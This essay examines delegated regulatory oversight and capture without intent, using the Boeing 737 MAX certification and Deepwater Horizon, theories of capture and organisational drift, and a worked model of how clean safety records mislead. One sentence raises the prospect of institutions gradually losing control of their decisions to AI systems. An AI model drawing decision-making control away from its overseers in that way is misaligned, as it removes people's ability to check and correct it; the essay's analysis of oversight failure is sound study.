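# Delegated oversight and regulatory capture without a conspirator, from Boeing and offshore drilling to AI

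## What delegated oversight is, and what "without a conspirator" means

Under delegated oversight, a regulated party, or someone it employs or pays, does checking on a public regulator's behalf. Governments use it in aviation, energy, medicine and finance, and it usually attracts little notice. The worry is that the industry can gain control of the checking even though nobody has bribed an official or planted one. The usual examples are two American disasters.

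Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), flight-control software called MCAS forced the nose down in both crashes because of a false reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft in March 2017. Some of the people who checked the design for the FAA were Boeing employees.

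On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while its crew was completing the Macondo well for the oil company BP. Eleven crew members died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. Graham and Reilly (2011), the co-chairs of the presidential commission on the spill, told Congress that a pressure test had shown that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed, but the test was wrongly judged a success. The safety regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), had no rules on how to run that test or what counted as passing.

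### Why regulators delegate

The simplest reason to delegate oversight is a shortage of staff. The FAA says on its website that it lacks the resources to keep up with an expanding industry. It therefore hands routine certification work to designees, who are private individuals or companies authorised to make findings on its behalf, and saves its own staff for safety-critical and novel questions. In *Aviation Safety* (2004), the GAO, Congress's audit office, counted about 13,600 designees, who did the "vast majority" of the FAA's safety certification work, from examining aircraft to giving pilots their medicals.

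After the second crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, estimated that taking all certification in-house would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, Aviation Today (2019) reported from the Senate hearing. The Associated Press' *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019) gives the sum as a yearly one. Elwell was defending the programme against criticism, and his estimate is little guide to the cost of taking back only a few critical checks.

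Money would not solve the whole problem, because much of the knowledge is held within the industry. Graham and Reilly point out that few people have the expertise that technically complex fields require, and that government often cannot match what private firms pay them. The GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993) describes the result at the FAA 25 years before the crashes. Certification staff turned over quickly, and the agency could not oversee the process effectively. Yet the auditors reported that the process was viewed as safe, and they credited the manufacturers' own commitment and expertise for keeping design problems rare. If the manufacturers were responsible for the good record, the FAA could not use it to judge whether its own checking worked.

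### Five forms

Delegated oversight comes in several forms, which differ in how much independent scrutiny they leave.

*Company employees act for the regulator.* This was the arrangement at Boeing. US law has long let the FAA appoint employees of aircraft manufacturers to, in the FAA's words, "act as surrogates" for the agency while the manufacturers pay them. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which dates from 2005, a company appoints and manages its own designees. Boeing's were called authorized representatives.

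*The inspected party pays an outside inspector.* In Europe, medical device makers hire private bodies to certify their devices. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) treats private certification of medical devices as a fairly hopeful precedent, and the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Bond issuers commonly paid those agencies for their ratings. An outside inspector has other clients, so it depends less on any one of them than an employee depends on an employer, but it can still lose business by being strict.

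*Industry writes standards that the government adopts as law.* The Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) adds 23 new standards to the US offshore rules and updates 40 others. The American Petroleum Institute (API), two gas-industry associations and a society of mechanical engineers developed them. The writer of a standard decides what the checker must look for, but doesn't do the checking. The API also lobbies for more offshore drilling. *API Is Compromised Says Deepwater Report*, from the campaign group Oil Change International, relays the spill commission's concern that the same body writes standards and lobbies.

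*Firms assess their own risks.* The regulator asks a company to work out what could go wrong and write a plan for it, then reviews the plan or the method. The Basel II banking accord of 2004 let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. In offshore drilling, a rule issued in October 2010, after Deepwater Horizon, requires each company to run its own safety management system, following a document the API wrote.

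*Firms certify themselves.* American car makers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. The regulator can test cars afterwards and order recalls.

Officials distinguish this last form from the first. "Delegation is not self-certification," the Department of Transportation insists, arguing that the FAA decides where to involve itself and keeps strict authority over its designees. But in 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks told a hearing that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves." Both positions can be true, because the FAA can hold every power the department lists and still use those powers so seldom that Brooks's description fits.

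### Capture, with and without intent

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is consistently directed toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that this must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself." On their view, benefiting from a regulation is not enough to show that an industry captured it, because the benefit could also come from bureaucratic drift, coincidence, mistakes, or good regulation that happens to suit the firms. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think careless accusations of capture are the more common error.

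On that strict definition, unintended capture is a contradiction in terms. Without the clause on intent, the definition covers any steady shift toward the industry, so capture can happen "without a conspirator". That phrase rules out bribery and covert agents (people inside an institution who secretly work for another party), but not companies that lobby openly and argue every case in their own favour. Most regulated companies do that, and a manufacturer that asks to take over one more inspection may sincerely believe the change is safe. Such a request does not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry "actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest," but fifty of them, all granted, could shift regulation toward the industry about as far as a deliberate campaign would.

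Cultural capture does not fall clearly on either side of this line. It works through shared outlook, status and relationships, without bribes or threats, and an official under its influence may not notice it. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if somebody in the industry set out to produce the effect, as they do with every other kind. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the public benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. A regulator that misses one fatal flaw may therefore be captured only weakly, or not at all.

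The same distinction explains why people bring up the pattern when they discuss AI. An institution that relies on AI systems for its judgments could gradually lose control of its decisions to them, even if no system is plotting against it.

### Four explanations of a failed regulator

A regulator can miss a fatal problem for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies, but people are quick to blame capture.

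*Bribery or infiltration* means that an official took money or favours, or was a covert agent. Before the oil spill, government inspectors had alleged that MMS employees accepted gifts from industry representatives and had sexual relationships with some of them. But the political scientist Christopher Carrigan, whose argument appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), replied that the misconduct largely occurred in the unit that collected revenue, which was separate in location and function from the offices that regulated safety. If Carrigan is right, the scandal was real but explains little about the spill, because corruption can account for a failed decision only if it reached the people who made that decision.

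*Deception by the regulated party* means that the regulator would have acted differently if it had known the truth. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and also blames "regulatory capture" at the FAA. These are separate charges, since a wholly independent agency can also be fooled. One of the committee's examples is hard to classify as either. Boeing's internal test data showed that one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result the pilot called catastrophic. Boeing withheld this from the FAA, but the committee concedes that no rule required the company to share it. Whatever one thinks of Boeing's conduct, the regulator left a gap in its oversight by not requiring such results.

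*Lack of resources* means that the regulator knew what to check but lacked the money or staff to do it. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) reported that MMS funding and technical staffing stayed flat or fell while offshore drilling grew. The Gulf of Mexico had about one inspector for every 54 facilities, while the Pacific region had one for every five. A lack of resources may explain the Gulf's ratio, but the gap between the regions also reflects how the agency allocated its inspectors.

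*Drift* is a gradual loss of control through many small decisions, each reasonable to those who made it. The FAA's own chronology of delegation fits this pattern. Fifty doctors received authority to examine pilots in 1927. Delegation extended to engineers and manufacturing inspectors in 1940 and to whole organisations in 1956. The manufacturing inspectors' remit grew in 1969 and again in 1979, and the first companies began operating under ODA in 2009. At each expansion, officials said that designees would serve the public faster than the FAA could. In 2018 Congress directed the agency to delegate more. But the pattern alone does not prove drift. Flying became much safer over the last two of those decades, and in 1973 the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, attributed the known problems mostly to how the FAA ran the system rather than to delegation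 itself.

Conflicting duties are another proposed explanation. MMS both collected revenue from offshore leases and policed safety on them, and Graham and Reilly argue that political demand for the revenue and industry pressure for quick permits made safety a lower priority. The belief that a double mandate harms a regulator is common enough that Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* tested it against data on a broad set of US federal agencies. Even if the belief holds for MMS, a double mandate is a source of pressure, and there must still be a mechanism by which that pressure affects oversight. It could reduce funding for inspectors, or it could bias many small decisions over time, which would be drift.

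### What would favour drift

Carpenter and Moss require three things of anyone who alleges capture: an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from it and toward the industry, and action and intent by the industry strong enough to have caused a good part of the shift. A claim of drift also needs the first two. For the first, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the statutes Congress has passed can stand in for the public interest. With that baseline, we can compare what the law required the regulator to check with who was checking it by the end. The shift must also favour the industry repeatedly, because plain mistakes should sometimes go against it.

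In place of intent, a claim of drift needs evidence that separates it from each of its rivals.

| Rival explanation | What it leads one to expect | What would favour drift instead |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery or infiltration | Money, favours or a covert agent, linked to the people who made the failed decision | Officials with nothing to gain, who gave their reasons openly at the time |
| Deception | A false or incomplete answer to something the regulator asked or had a right to be told | Facts within reach that nobody at the regulator had the job of looking at |
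| Lack of resources | Staff who tried to check and could not, and checking that recovers when funding does | Checks given up although the regulator could afford them |

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council note that no regulator had to review the result of the pressure test at Macondo, and that a review might have exposed the danger before work continued. This counts against deception as the main explanation, since a company doesn't need to hide a result that no regulator asks to see. It is evidence of drift only if drift includes keeping the same rules while the industry moves into deeper water and those rules cover less of what it does, because MMS cannot have drifted away from a check it never made. That seems a fair extension of the idea, but this kind of drift is harder to tell apart from a lack of money and expertise.

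According to the House Committee, career FAA officials documented cases in which managers overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's behest. Neither a lack of resources nor deception explains these cases well, because the experts had done the work and seen the problem. The cases look closer to capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense than to drift, because a company that presses managers to overrule their engineers is acting with a purpose.

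Failure to find a bribe is, by itself, weak evidence of drift. If it were enough, every failure without a culprit would count as drift, and no finding could ever count against the claim. Failure to find a bribe means more when investigators had the power and the documents to find one. Even then, a finding of drift also needs a dated series of decisions, with the reasons people gave when they made them, that together moved the checking away from the regulator.

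The four explanations can also be true together. Regulators often delegate because they are understaffed, and a company's concealment is more likely to succeed once the officials who would have asked awkward questions have gone. In a mixed case, it is useful to ask whether the same concealment or tight budget would have led to the same failure if the regulator had still been doing the checks it used to do. If so, drift adds little to the explanation.

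## Theories of how control drifts when nobody intends it

Theories of how industries gain control of their regulators differ in how much intention they assume. They range from economists' accounts, in which an industry comes close to buying that control, to safety researchers' accounts of organisations that lose control of a hazard while everyone in them does their normal work.

### Deals

The best-known theory is that industries buy favourable regulation. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) begins with the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Political parties supply these favours in return for votes and resources such as campaign money. The public loses more than the industry gains, but it rarely fights back because each voter loses only a little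 from each of many policies, and learning about any one of them takes more effort than it is worth. Stigler's leading example was the quota on imported oil, which he thought cost Americans at least $5 billion a year.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railroads carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete well. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tested the theory on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, but admitted that those results were not robust.

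The industries Stigler described wanted more regulation, but an aircraft maker or an oil company usually wants less from a safety inspector. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get rules or enforcement weakened below what the law intended, and they think much of the recent discussion of capture is about this kind. Stigler's logic still applies well enough, because a manufacturer cares a great deal about an inspection that its customers have never heard of.

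Stigler's method for detecting when an industry has bought regulation works badly for unintended drift. He told researchers to deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Drift cannot exist under that rule, because any outcome that suits an industry counts as proof that somebody wanted it. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost always find some. A reassessment in ProMarket, fifty years after Stigler's article appeared, puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

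Stigler thought it pointless to preach to commissioners who favoured the industry they regulated, and wanted their rewards to be unrelated to their services to it. This advice is equally good when the industry has bought no influence, as with a designee whom nobody has ever tried to bribe.

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, model capture as a bargain over hidden information. A firm knows how cheaply it can operate and Congress does not, so the firm can collect more than it needs. A regulatory agency sometimes finds evidence that the firm's costs are low, and can either report it or claim to have found nothing. A low-cost firm earns more if the agency stays silent, so it will offer the agency a share of the gain. Congress can respond by paying the agency more for evidence than the firm would pay for silence. It can also change the firm's terms so that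 the firm gains less from hiding low costs, although the firm then has less reason to keep its costs down.

In the model in *The politics of government decision-making*, an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant than when it gains from informing it. A summary of the working-paper version contrasts this with theories in which regulation goes to the highest bidder.

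The model applies to delegated oversight, where rewarding silence is easier. A firm that wants to reward an outside agency for silence has to find a way to deliver the reward, and the law usually forbids the obvious ones. A firm that employs the checker already pays a salary and decides on promotions, so it needs no separate bargain. But the checker in the model knows what they are hiding. A designee who sincerely believes that the design is safe has made no deal, so explaining that belief takes a different kind of theory.

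### Influence without a deal

The idea that regulators adopt the industry's view without being pushed is older than the economic theory of regulatory capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will incline to "the business and railroad view of things." Capture scholars have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a forecast by someone with an interest in the matter, and doesn't show that the commission behaved this way. Olney also didn't explain how the change would happen.

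*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) tries to explain why US bank regulators spent two decades adopting positions that the banks favoured. Bribes and job offers did not seem a full explanation to Kwak, because many of the officials seemed honestly to believe that free financial markets were good for the public. He proposes that regulators lean toward the views of people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), and people they know and will meet again (relationships).

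Experiments support each of these. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In a bargaining game, players got better offers if the experimenters had named them "stars", supposedly for their score on a trivia quiz but in effect by chance. A study found that supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how fast the colleagues behind them worked, because those colleagues could watch them, but only if they often shared shifts.

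In regulation, an official who has to choose between technical arguments that the evidence does not settle would tend to trust the people who seem familiar or impressive. Those people come mostly from the industry, because the industry sends someone to every meeting and other groups can't. The head of the US derivatives regulator estimated in 2011 that over 90% of its 475 recent meetings on new rules had been with large institutions or corporations. Kwak also describes a bank executive who greeted a stranger at a meeting, thinking they were from the new consumer protection agency. The stranger, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

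The theory is weakest where it applies laboratory results to real agencies. Games played for small sums show that people favour their own group, but they don't show that a regulator approved something it would otherwise have refused. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, and he repeats this concession in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). The same mechanisms can also work against an industry. People often join the Environmental Protection Agency because they want to protect the environment, and identifying with that goal distances them from the companies they regulate.

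Kwak's argument applies more easily to a company's own designees than to the officials he had in mind. Designees work in the company's buildings and report to its managers, and most of the people whose respect they want are colleagues. All three influences draw them toward the company's view, even if nobody lobbies them.

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig reached a similar conclusion by studying the US Congress, and they call the problem institutional corruption. Thompson distinguished it from bribery in the 1990s. A legislator who takes a campaign contribution gains something the job legitimately requires, but may give service in return that damages the legislature. Lessig later widened the idea to include any systemic and strategic influence, even a legal and currently ethical one, that weakens public trust in an institution or the institution's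 ability to serve its purpose.

His central mechanism is dependence. An institution meant to answer to one party, such as voters, comes to need something from another, such as donors' money. Its members learn what keeps the money coming and adjust their conduct, often before anyone asks. Nobody has broken a rule, and each member can truthfully deny having sold a vote. A regulator that cannot do its work without a company's engineers depends on that company in much the same way.

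Lessig's word "strategic" implies some purpose, so his account does not describe pure drift. But it draws attention away from the character of the people involved. Replacing a dependent official with a more honest one will not help much if the new official needs the same money or the same engineers.

### Control lost inside organisations

Sociologists and safety researchers usually start from an accident and work backwards. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas to damage them. On several earlier flights it had done so. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers handled the damage in a repeating sequence:

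1. They saw a sign of possible danger.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk had gone up.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew, and came back.

The safe return then became evidence for the next review, and damage within the range of earlier flights no longer looked like a departure from the design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and documented their reasons, but the standard they used to judge the next sign of trouble had changed.

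*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a danger that nobody sees in full, whereas Vaughan's engineers could see the damage. Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictures work as movement within a space that has three edges. The company goes broke beyond the first edge, the staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. People constantly make small changes to how they work. Managers push them away from the financial edge, and the wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork. Both pressures act every day and push people toward the edge where accidents happen.

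Safety engineers protect hazardous systems with several independent defences, which Rasmussen argues makes drift harder to notice. If one defence lapses, the others still hold and nothing happens, so the person who let it lapse concludes that the shortcut was harmless. But its safety depends on what other people, perhaps in another department or company, have done to the remaining defences. Rasmussen expects all the defences to decay over time when cost pressure dominates.

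Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The ship's designers, the port's designers and the managers responsible for cargo, passengers and schedules each made decisions that reduced the safety margin. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see the combined effect of these decisions. An ordinary lapse by one person was then enough to capsize the ship. He thinks that if some extra precaution had prevented that lapse, another would probably have set off the accident later.

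Under delegated oversight, the designee and the regulator are two such defences. A designee under time pressure may check a little less thoroughly because the regulator will look again, and a short-staffed regulator may review a little less because the designee is reliable, with no visible result from either change.

Rasmussen saw the advantage of delegation, in which rules set a goal and companies choose the method. Companies know their own work, and American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. But he thought delegation required decision-makers to have accurate information about how close they were to the limit of safe operation, because no control system "will perform better than its measuring channel." He also thought safety campaigns help, but only for as long as somebody keeps them up, because the opposing pressure never stops.

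Snook's *Friendly Fire* examines a case with no commercial pressure. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Officials investigated the shootdown for almost two years with virtually unlimited resources and found no culprit. Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributes the accident to "practical drift", his term for the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure.

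Planners first write rules for a large operation in which all the parts must work closely together. On most days the parts have little to do with one another and the full rules seem excessive, so each unit adapts them to its own work, and the adaptations succeed. *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) sums up this stage for safety managers as behaviour getting loose when procedures are too tight. But each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules. Eventually two units do have to work closely together, and they act on incompatible ideas of what the other is doing.

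That last step matters for a regulator and its designees. Under the regulator's manual, the designee is supposed to raise certain questions, but the designee has fallen out of the habit. If the regulator's staff still plan their work from the manual, they'll leave out checks that nobody else is doing.

Vaughan, Rasmussen and Snook all built their theories largely from disasters. Many organisations accept anomalies, trim margins and ignore parts of their manuals without ever having a serious accident, but few researchers write books about them. So we can't tell from disasters alone how often drift leads to harm, or whether organisations with good records drift less. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the movement toward the edge of safe operation in a variety of scenarios. This shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but because the model is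 built on his assumptions, we can't use it to test whether real organisations satisfy them.

### Is it capture?

Most of this isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's test of intent. If a company hires an inspector's old friends to make the inspector more lenient, that could be capture, even if the inspector never notices. It could not be capture if the company hired them because they were good engineers, even if the inspector became just as lenient.

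Carpenter and Moss draw the line there for practical reasons. Every regulated company has a motive to weaken its regulator, so a charge of capture based on motive alone would fit any agency. People who diagnose capture also tend to recommend abolishing the regulation, which makes little sense when the problem is that the regulator has stopped checking.

The usual reply is that intent makes no difference to the loss of control. Passengers on an aircraft with an unexamined flaw are in equal danger whether the manufacturer schemed to avoid the examination or everyone got out of the habit of doing it. Kwak takes roughly this position. He grants that cultural capture is "not necessarily capture" as Carpenter and Moss define it, but keeps the word because the result can be identical. Even Carpenter and Moss's scale from weak to strong capture measures what the public loses, not how much the industry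 intended.

The reply seems right about the harm. But intent still matters, as it does when the law separates murder from accidental killing, because it affects what will happen after a reform. A company that wants control of its regulator will look for another way to get it if a reform blocks the first, and investigators can find and punish the people responsible. After drift there may be nobody to punish, as Snook's case shows, and the same ordinary pressures will start to weaken whatever replaces the old arrangement. It therefore seems better to reserve "capture" for cases with evidence of intent, and to measure lost control the same way whatever the cause.

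Capture is hard to measure because people often disagree about what the public interest is. Kwak notes that a bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad, since a reasonable gamble can fail. A good outcome does not prove that a policy was good, either. This is a bigger problem for delegated oversight, because officials who want to delegate more usually cite a good safety record, which can also result from luck.

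### How little a clean record shows

A made-up example shows how weak that evidence can be. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real regulator.

Suppose that a new design contains a serious hazard. The company's designee catches and reports it with probability *q*. The regulator re-examines a share *a* of all the work, and detects a hazard in the work it re-examines with probability *d*, so its overall chance of catching something the designee missed is *a* × *d*. The hazard escapes only if both of them miss it:

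chance of escape = (1 − *q*)(1 − *ad*)

Suppose that under close oversight the designee catches 90% of hazards, and the regulator re-examines half the work and detects 80% of the hazards in it. The chance of a hazard escaping both is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. If under loose oversight the designee catches 70%, and the regulator re-examines a tenth of the work and detects half of the hazards in it, the chance is 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.285. Suppose also that the industry produces 20 new programmes a year and one in 100 contains a serious hazard.

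| | Close oversight | Loose oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Designee catches and reports (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share the regulator re-examines (*a*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Regulator's detection rate there (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a hazard escapes | 0.06 | 0.285 |
| Expected escapes per year | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| Chance of ten years with no escape | about 89% | about 57% |

The loose system lets through nearly five times as many hazards as the close one, but it is still more likely than not to go a decade without letting any through. Someone who at first thought the two systems equally likely, and then saw ten clean years, should put the chance that the close system was in place at only about 61%. Reaching 95% would take about 65 clean years, and no industry keeps the same technology and inspectors for that long.

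The formula also shows why the people who loosen oversight may see nothing wrong with it. Suppose the regulator cuts the share it re-examines from 50% to 45% and changes nothing else. The chance of escape rises from 0.06 to 0.064, or one extra escape in about 1,250 years. An official could make a good case for that cut if it freed staff for more urgent work. The next official could make nearly as good a case for another cut, and would have a longer clean record to cite.

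In this example, the designee's decline matters more than the regulator's. If only *q* falls, from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of escape triples to 0.18. If only the regulator's two figures fall, it rises to 0.095. But the designee and the regulator may well decline together, since a designee whose work nobody re-examines has less reason to be thorough.

Two of the simplifications make the clean record look more informative than it would be in practice. The first is that every escaped hazard causes an accident within ten years. If only half of them do, the chance of an accident-free decade is about 94% under close oversight and 75% under loose oversight, which makes the two kinds of oversight even harder to tell apart. The second is that the regulator is as likely to catch a hazard the designee missed as any other. If the regulator and the designee rely on the same data and training, their errors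 will be correlated, and they will tend to miss the same hazards. In the extreme case, the regulator misses everything the designee misses, and the chance of escape under close oversight is 0.1 instead of 0.06.

Real regulators also receive reports of defects and near misses, which are far more common than accidents and could reveal a decline sooner. But under delegated oversight, many of those reports come from the designees, and a designee who has become less likely to notice or report problems will send in fewer of them. The regulator could then mistake the falling count for an improvement.

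Rasmussen distinguishes workplace injuries, which are frequent enough for a company to judge its safety by counting them, from accidents such as a nuclear meltdown, which have to be so rare that past accidents cannot guide the design. To prevent the rare accidents, engineers rely on several independent defences instead. This strategy assumes that somebody tests each defence separately while the plant is running, because a single defence fails often enough to measure even when all of them failing together is too rare to measure.

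A regulator can do the same with *q* and *d*. It can use back-checks, in which an independent party repeats an inspection to test whether the first was accurate. It can also give designees 30 designs, each with a known flaw, without telling them that it is a test. Designees who catch 90% of hazards would find about 27 of the flaws, while those who catch 70% would find about 21 and would reach 27 less than once in a hundred tests. This test would distinguish the two kinds of designee better than 50 years without an accident would.

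## Accident investigations: the FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Over 18 months, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records on the 737 MAX from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and held about two dozen official interviews. It blamed the crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It did not list bribery among the causes, which is some evidence against it given how many records its staff could read. It is harder to tell whether the FAA knew too little about the aircraft because Boeing misled it or because the FAA had delegated so much of the checking to Boeing.

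### How ODA changed the designee's job

Before ODA, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work. ODA moved the authority from the engineer to the company, and Boeing appointed about 1,500 designees with little FAA involvement.

Boeing's managers and a layer of advisers now stood between these designees and the FAA's engineers. The FAA had partly intended this, because designees' questions were taking up its experts' time. But the arrangement also filtered out information the experts would have wanted. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It found that designees could contact the FAA to clarify an approved way of showing compliance,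 but that Boeing's procedures prevented "free communication of issues/concerns."

The designees' incentives may have changed too. A former Boeing safety engineer who worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make. The engineer thought this check was gone. That is one person's recollection, and the FAA could be slow to carry out the old threat. It began to worry about one individual designee's work in 1997 but did not end the appointment until 2001.

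The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was small. JATR counted 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers. By either count, there were more than 60 designees for every FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. JATR found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and that some of these staff were new to the work.

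A small office can oversee a large one if it picks the right things to look at, but in 2015 the Inspector General found that FAA staff were not fully doing this, and that the problems they found at ODA companies were often minor, such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff warned that the Boeing office was "focused on meeting Boeing certification needs" and gave little time to oversight. Unions have an interest in arguing for more staff, but the auditors had said much the same.

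The FAA also had direct evidence of divided loyalty among designees. In December 2015 it signed a settlement with Boeing that closed 13 enforcement cases and investigations. According to the House Committee, the FAA had found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. The settlement stated that the holders of the top two posts in Boeing's ODA unit "will not advocate" for Boeing. The FAA therefore knew about the problem more than a year before it certified the MAX, and during that year it gave Boeing more of the work.

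Boeing was not the only company with this conflict. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Richard Kucera, a former GE Aviation engineer, says he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also being responsible for preparing them to pass. He thought this crossed "a line that should not be crossed."

### MCAS and its safety documents

In 2011 Boeing decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because Airbus was about to sell a more fuel-efficient competitor. The update needed larger engines. The 737 sits so low that its existing engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward. As a result, at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), engine thrust could push the nose up further, toward a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one steep test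 turn, the control column also went slack in a way that FAA rules did not allow.

Boeing first considered attaching small metal vanes to the wings, but chose software instead. That software, MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In the original design, it worked only at higher speeds and in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

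On March 30, 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved a redesign of MCAS that let it work at lower speeds too and move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. It could also activate repeatedly. An earlier version, which Boeing built for a US Air Force tanker, had more safeguards: it took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia, the MAX's version activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

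The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing while the company was developing MCAS. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. JATR looked at certification plans and reported that the FAA initially delegated about 40% of them. It also said that letting a company accept such plans did not seem to be common FAA practice, although it had not studied other companies thoroughly.

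These counts give every task equal weight, so they could overstate what the FAA gave up. If the agency had handed over 51 routine tasks and kept the safety-critical ones, it would have been using ODA as intended. The documents on MCAS are a better guide to what the FAA gave up, since MCAS was new to commercial aircraft.

Two safety analyses contained most of the important information about MCAS. In April 2015 the FAA delegated several documents about the stabilizer to Boeing but retained the stabilizer safety analysis. Boeing submitted a revised version of that analysis in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA retained the other analysis, which covered the automatic flight controls, until January 2017. It then rejected the latest revision because some information needed correcting, but authorised Boeing to approve the corrected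 version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

One innocent explanation is that most questions are settled near the end of a long project, so it may seem wasteful to have a scarce FAA engineer check that the last corrections were made. The House Committee blames the extent of the delegation on a lack of staff. An internal FAA memo from June 2019 describes a similar decision about lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Its author objected that managers were delegating a safety assessment only because the FAA could not "support the airplane delivery schedule." If the same thing happened on the MAX, a lack of resources and drift both contributed, because the FAA had too few engineers to keep up with Boeing's schedule and gave up checks rather than make Boeing wait.

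### What designees knew and the FAA did not

The House Committee describes four episodes in which Boeing's designees knew something important and did not pass it on to the FAA.

The best-known case is a simulator test, held by November 2012, in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. The FAA had not yet delegated most of the work. Another pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. An engineer then emailed Boeing's test pilots to ask how to classify the failure. Boeing chose "hazardous", which assumed that trained pilots would respond fast enough, over "catastrophic", which assumed that some would not. FAA guidance says that no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure, so a "catastrophic" rating would have cast doubt on a design that depended on one sensor.

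Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document. At least four designees wrote, reviewed, approved or received the document. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the result.

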